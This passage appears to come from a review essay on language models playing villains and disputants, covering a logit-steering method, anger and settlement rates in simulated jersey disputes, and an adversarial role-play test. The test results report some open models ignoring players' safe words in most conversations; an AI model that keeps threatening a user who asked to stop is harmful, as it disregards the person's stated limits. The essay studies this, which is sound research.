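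Jun and colleagues also rewrote the same characters with the opposite values. Turning moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, but turning immoral ones moral raised it by only 3.5. The gap seems to depend on a character's values rather than their identity. But the rewriting itself probably lowers scores too, since a profile can lose its coherence when half of it changes. Otherwise, the gain would probably be closer to the loss.

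### What the model leaves out

Results from the same study may help explain why hostility turns shallow. As Jun and colleagues put more immoral characters into a scene, the scores hardly changed when they classified the characters by personality traits, such as extraversion. The scores fell most steeply when they classified them by motives, particularly goals and moral values. A model can apparently keep a villain's temperament but lose the villain's motives. In the siblings' scene, Ruth would be as sharp-tongued as the prompt requires but would forget that she is trying to get Daniel out by the end of the month.

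A further experiment suggests that some of the missing ability is present in the models. Each time a model chooses the next token, it gives every candidate a score. Jun and colleagues calculated these scores twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that left out most of the immoral details, and exaggerated the difference:

z = z_full + α × (z_full − z_clean)

With α set to 1, as in the experiment, a word that scores 2.0 with the full profile and 1.5 with the cleaned one gets a final score of 2.5. This makes words that fit the character's worse side more likely without retraining the model.

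Fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. This adjustment shouldn't have helped so much if the models had been unable to write such characters. And if GPT-4o had merely been rewarding niceness, making the characters nastier should have lowered their scores. Jun and colleagues report that human evaluators saw the same trends. An instruction to stay in character had far less effect, raising Qwen3-8B's average for immoral scenes from 18.9 to 19.7 and lowering its average for moral ones from 24.9 to 23.3.

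The adjustment didn't eliminate the gap, so lack of skill may still account for part of it. A good test would be to have models play virtuous schemers, such as a spy who has to lie to her captors for a whole scene to protect a friend. The difficulty would be in writing deception if models played her as badly as they play deceitful villains, and in the villains' morals if they played her well.

### Angrier than people, but ready to settle

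*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* shows that anger and agreement can rise together. The study compared 248 human disputes over a jersey for a sick nephew, the same ones used in Kwon and colleagues' work on personality, with 250 disputes by each of four chat models. The researchers gave the models personality profiles that matched the distribution among the people. A classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1.

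The table gives the average anger over a conversation. For the models, this is the human average plus the gap the study reports. The last two columns show how much further the models' conversations were from human ones than human conversations were from each other. To compare the course of anger, the researchers used a method that lines up two curves even if one rises and falls faster. For strategy, they compared how often the speakers made concessions, threats, appeals to fairness and other types of statement. In both columns, 0 would be a perfect match.

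| Speakers | Average anger | Walked away (%) | Gap in course of anger | Gap in strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22 | 0.195 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 18 | 0.465 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.018 |

No model came closest to people on every measure. GPT-4.1's characters were the most humanlike in how angry they were, how their anger changed during the dispute, and how much the buyer and seller picked up each other's language. Claude's characters were by far the closest to people in strategy, including their use of facts and threats. They were also the angriest, at more than twice the human level, and the most willing to settle. People walked away from about one dispute in eight, while Claude's characters hardly ever did.

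Claude's quarrels all ended in a deal, but one side usually did better than the other. The two sides' final scores differed by an average of 34.5 points, almost the same as for people (33.9).

The anger figures may be too high, because the classifier may mistake firmness for anger. In a sample conversation by Claude, the buyer thanks the seller for an offer and explains that "the apology is important to me". The classifier gave this courteous message 0.87 for anger. If such errors are common, they could also help explain why Kwon and colleagues, who counted types of statement instead, found that Claude rarely turned hostile. A character can also sound upset while making a reasonable proposal.

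The people in the comparison were online participants who were also playing a buyer or seller in a story, and none of them had a sick nephew or a damaged business. The researchers acknowledge that such role-play may not reflect how people behave in real disputes. Real customers might be angrier and walk away more often, which would make the models' anger look less excessive and Claude's record of settling even stranger.

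### Does prompted hostility fade?

Jenny, the bitter interviewee in Magee and colleagues' experiment, had softened after ten exchanges. The jersey disputes show why it is hard to tell whether this is typical. In Claude's sample conversation, anger starts at 0.93 and drops to 0.15 by the sixth message, when the two sides begin to trade offers. It rises to 0.96 as they argue about who should apologise, then falls to 0.10 when the buyer accepts a deal. A character who calms down after getting an apology has a reason to. The gap in the course of anger doesn't show whether models soften too quickly either, because it would be large whether a model's anger faded too soon or lasted too long.

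*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) put villains under more direct pressure. Three chat models played the antagonist in a game, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but to respect the player's safety signals, such as a safe word. GPT-5-mini took the part of the players, who bargained, pleaded, appealed to the villain's better nature or asked questions about the game itself. Each villain model had 240 conversations of eight turns.

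Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of them. Most of these breaks occurred when players used the game's controls or stepped outside the story, so they are not quite the same as a villain backing down within it. Answering such a player out of character may be helpful behavior. Ghate and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes Claude less likely to inhabit the role, but they didn't test this.

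The researchers also tested the models as tutors, financial advisers, job interviewers and office assistants. Across all the roles, the models first violated an instruction, on average, between turns 1.8 and 4.7, which looks more like early failure than slow decline. But the players had goals designed to make the models fail, and the conversations lasted only eight turns, which left little time for a mood to wear off. To measure directly how a mood fades, researchers would have to give a character a grievance that nobody in the scene can settle, then have readers rate the character's hostility and commitment to their aim after every turn.

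### Characters who are too hostile

Some prompted characters disagree too much. Buyers and sellers played by Gemini walked away from 53% of their disputes, four times the human rate, after talking for about twice as many rounds as people did. A researcher who used them to predict customer behavior would expect far too many failed negotiations. Training the model to be less agreeable would be unlikely to fix this.

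Anger also varied less in all four models' disputes than in people's, where some pairs stayed calm and others were furious. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human variation. The result is a kind of caricature, because each conversation might be believable by itself, but together they make it seem that everyone who receives the wrong jersey reacts in much the same way.

The open models in Ghate and colleagues' game failed differently, with Qwen3-32B ignoring the player's safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%. The researchers searched for behaviour that would cause failures, so these rates would probably be lower with ordinary players. Even so, a villain who keeps threatening a player who has asked to stop is no better written than one who drops the role.

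None of these characters was a political partisan, and a dispute about a refund can't show whether an agent with strong political views would be more extreme than the person it represents. Chuang and colleagues' method could test this, because each of their agents represents a real participant who rated the same proposition in private. If the agents started a discussion further from the middle of the scale than the people they represent, they would be caricatures, even if they all agreed by the end.
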